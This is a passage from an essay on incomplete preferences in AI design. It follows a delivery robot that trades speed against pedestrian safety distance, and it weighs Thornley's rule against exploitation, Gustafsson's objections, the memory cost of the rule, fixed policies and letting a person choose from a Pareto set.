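Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what choices are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent continues only if some outcome ahead is not worse than any option it is giving up, so the rule always leaves it something to choose. The agent also never has to take an option worse than one the rule has excluded. If the rule excludes an option for being worse than a rejected one, then by transitivity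 it also excludes anything worse than that option.

The rule also blocks the four-point version. A robot that reaches point 4 has turned down S, so it must refuse S-minus and take F. At point 2 it has turned down F-minus, so it must refuse the five-minute run. Going on from point 1 can now lead only to F or S. F is better than F-minus, and S is no worse than F-minus, so the same caution that trapped the robot before now leads it to go on.

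Gustafsson considers a similar proposal, that agents should stick to a plan as long as they don't prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but doubts that it does. At the junction, F is no longer available, and its loss is a sunk cost. If the robot has no preference between S and F-minus, he sees nothing irrational in choosing F-minus.

Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of any agent, while Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, which is the relevant question for a designer. Even if a robot at the junction has no reason to care about F, the designer has a reason to build one that does, because such a robot will never finish with F-minus when it could have had F. The exploitation argument therefore doesn't show that a designer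 must fill the gaps in a rater's preferences.

### The cost in memory

The rule does make the robot harder to build. Two robots can reach the same junction with the same options, when one has passed up F and the other came from a depot where F was never available. The rule forbids the first robot from choosing F-minus but allows the second to choose it. As on the two-block street, the right action depends on the past, so the designer has to add the rejected options to the state.

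The robot doesn't need to remember every option it has rejected. If it has rejected both F and F-minus, it can forget F-minus, because anything worse than F-minus is also worse than F. In general, it has to keep only the maximal rejected options. There may still be many of these, and when outcomes depend on chance, each is a lottery that the robot has to describe by its expected score on every utility.

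A simpler rule, which needs no such memory, is that the robot switches only to something strictly better than what it already has. This keeps a robot with F from ending up with F-minus. But suppose a robot that has F-minus could switch to S and then from S to F. It will refuse the first switch because S is not strictly better than F-minus, so it never reaches F.

Choosing a whole policy once is a simpler way to avoid the problem. From the depot, the policy "drive to the junction and turn back" produces F-minus. It is never on the front, because "take the high street" produces F, which is better. If the designer picks a policy from the front and the robot carries it out in full, the robot has no later choice to get wrong.

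Gustafsson objects that an agent able to bind itself in this way faces a different problem from the original one, because binding is an extra option that might have drawbacks. The objection is fair as a point about rationality, but a designer who installs a fixed policy has that option anyway.

The trap returns if the robot plans again at every junction using only its utilities, or if the designer updates it repeatedly. A company that replaces F with S in one release and S with F-minus in the next has made the same two trades, even if every robot followed a fixed policy. Comparing new releases with earlier ones would catch the mistake, as it would with near-ties. Using one fixed weighting to settle every unranked pair would prevent it, since an agent that always maximizes the same score never switches to an option that scores lower. But that weighting ranks S against F, which the rater declined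 to do.

### Leaving the choice to a person

The remaining possibility is to train a set of policies and let somebody choose one. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train such a set using welfare functions, which combine several returns into one number, taking account of how evenly they are spread. They train more than one policy because a policy that is fair under one user's priorities may not suit another's.

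A person can still choose badly from a good set of policies. Any two policies on a front with different scores involve a conflict between objectives, so the person is left with the comparisons that raters find hardest. The consumer experiments described earlier suggest, though only indirectly, that people will want to put off such a choice.

The choice also depends on which policies the person sees. In the example of Lu and colleagues, if the designer builds the set from weighted sums, the person will see P1, P2 and P4. However closely the designer spaces the weights, the set will almost never include a policy between P2, with a safety score of 8, and P4, with a score of 2. Someone who wanted a safety score of 5 could not tell from this set that it was possible.

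Postponing the choice preserves part of the rater's judgement. The rater accepted any exchange rate from about 1.67 to 5 minutes of delivery time per metre of space. Whoever chooses between F and S stays within that range, and is never shown F-minus if F is available. But the person choosing decides the weighting within the range. S takes five minutes longer than F and leaves 1.2 metres more space, so someone who chooses S values a metre at about 4.2 minutes or more, and someone who chooses F values it at that much or less.

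The weighting is at least easier to inspect than one implicit in a reward model. A designer can calculate the implied rate, show it to the person before they confirm the choice, and keep a record of it. A reward model trained without the unranked pairs also implies a rate, but nobody has agreed to it.

Sen points out that preferences can also depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A pedestrian might accept a robot passing at 0.3 metres if the city had set that distance after a public consultation, but object to the same distance if the delivery company had picked it from a menu.
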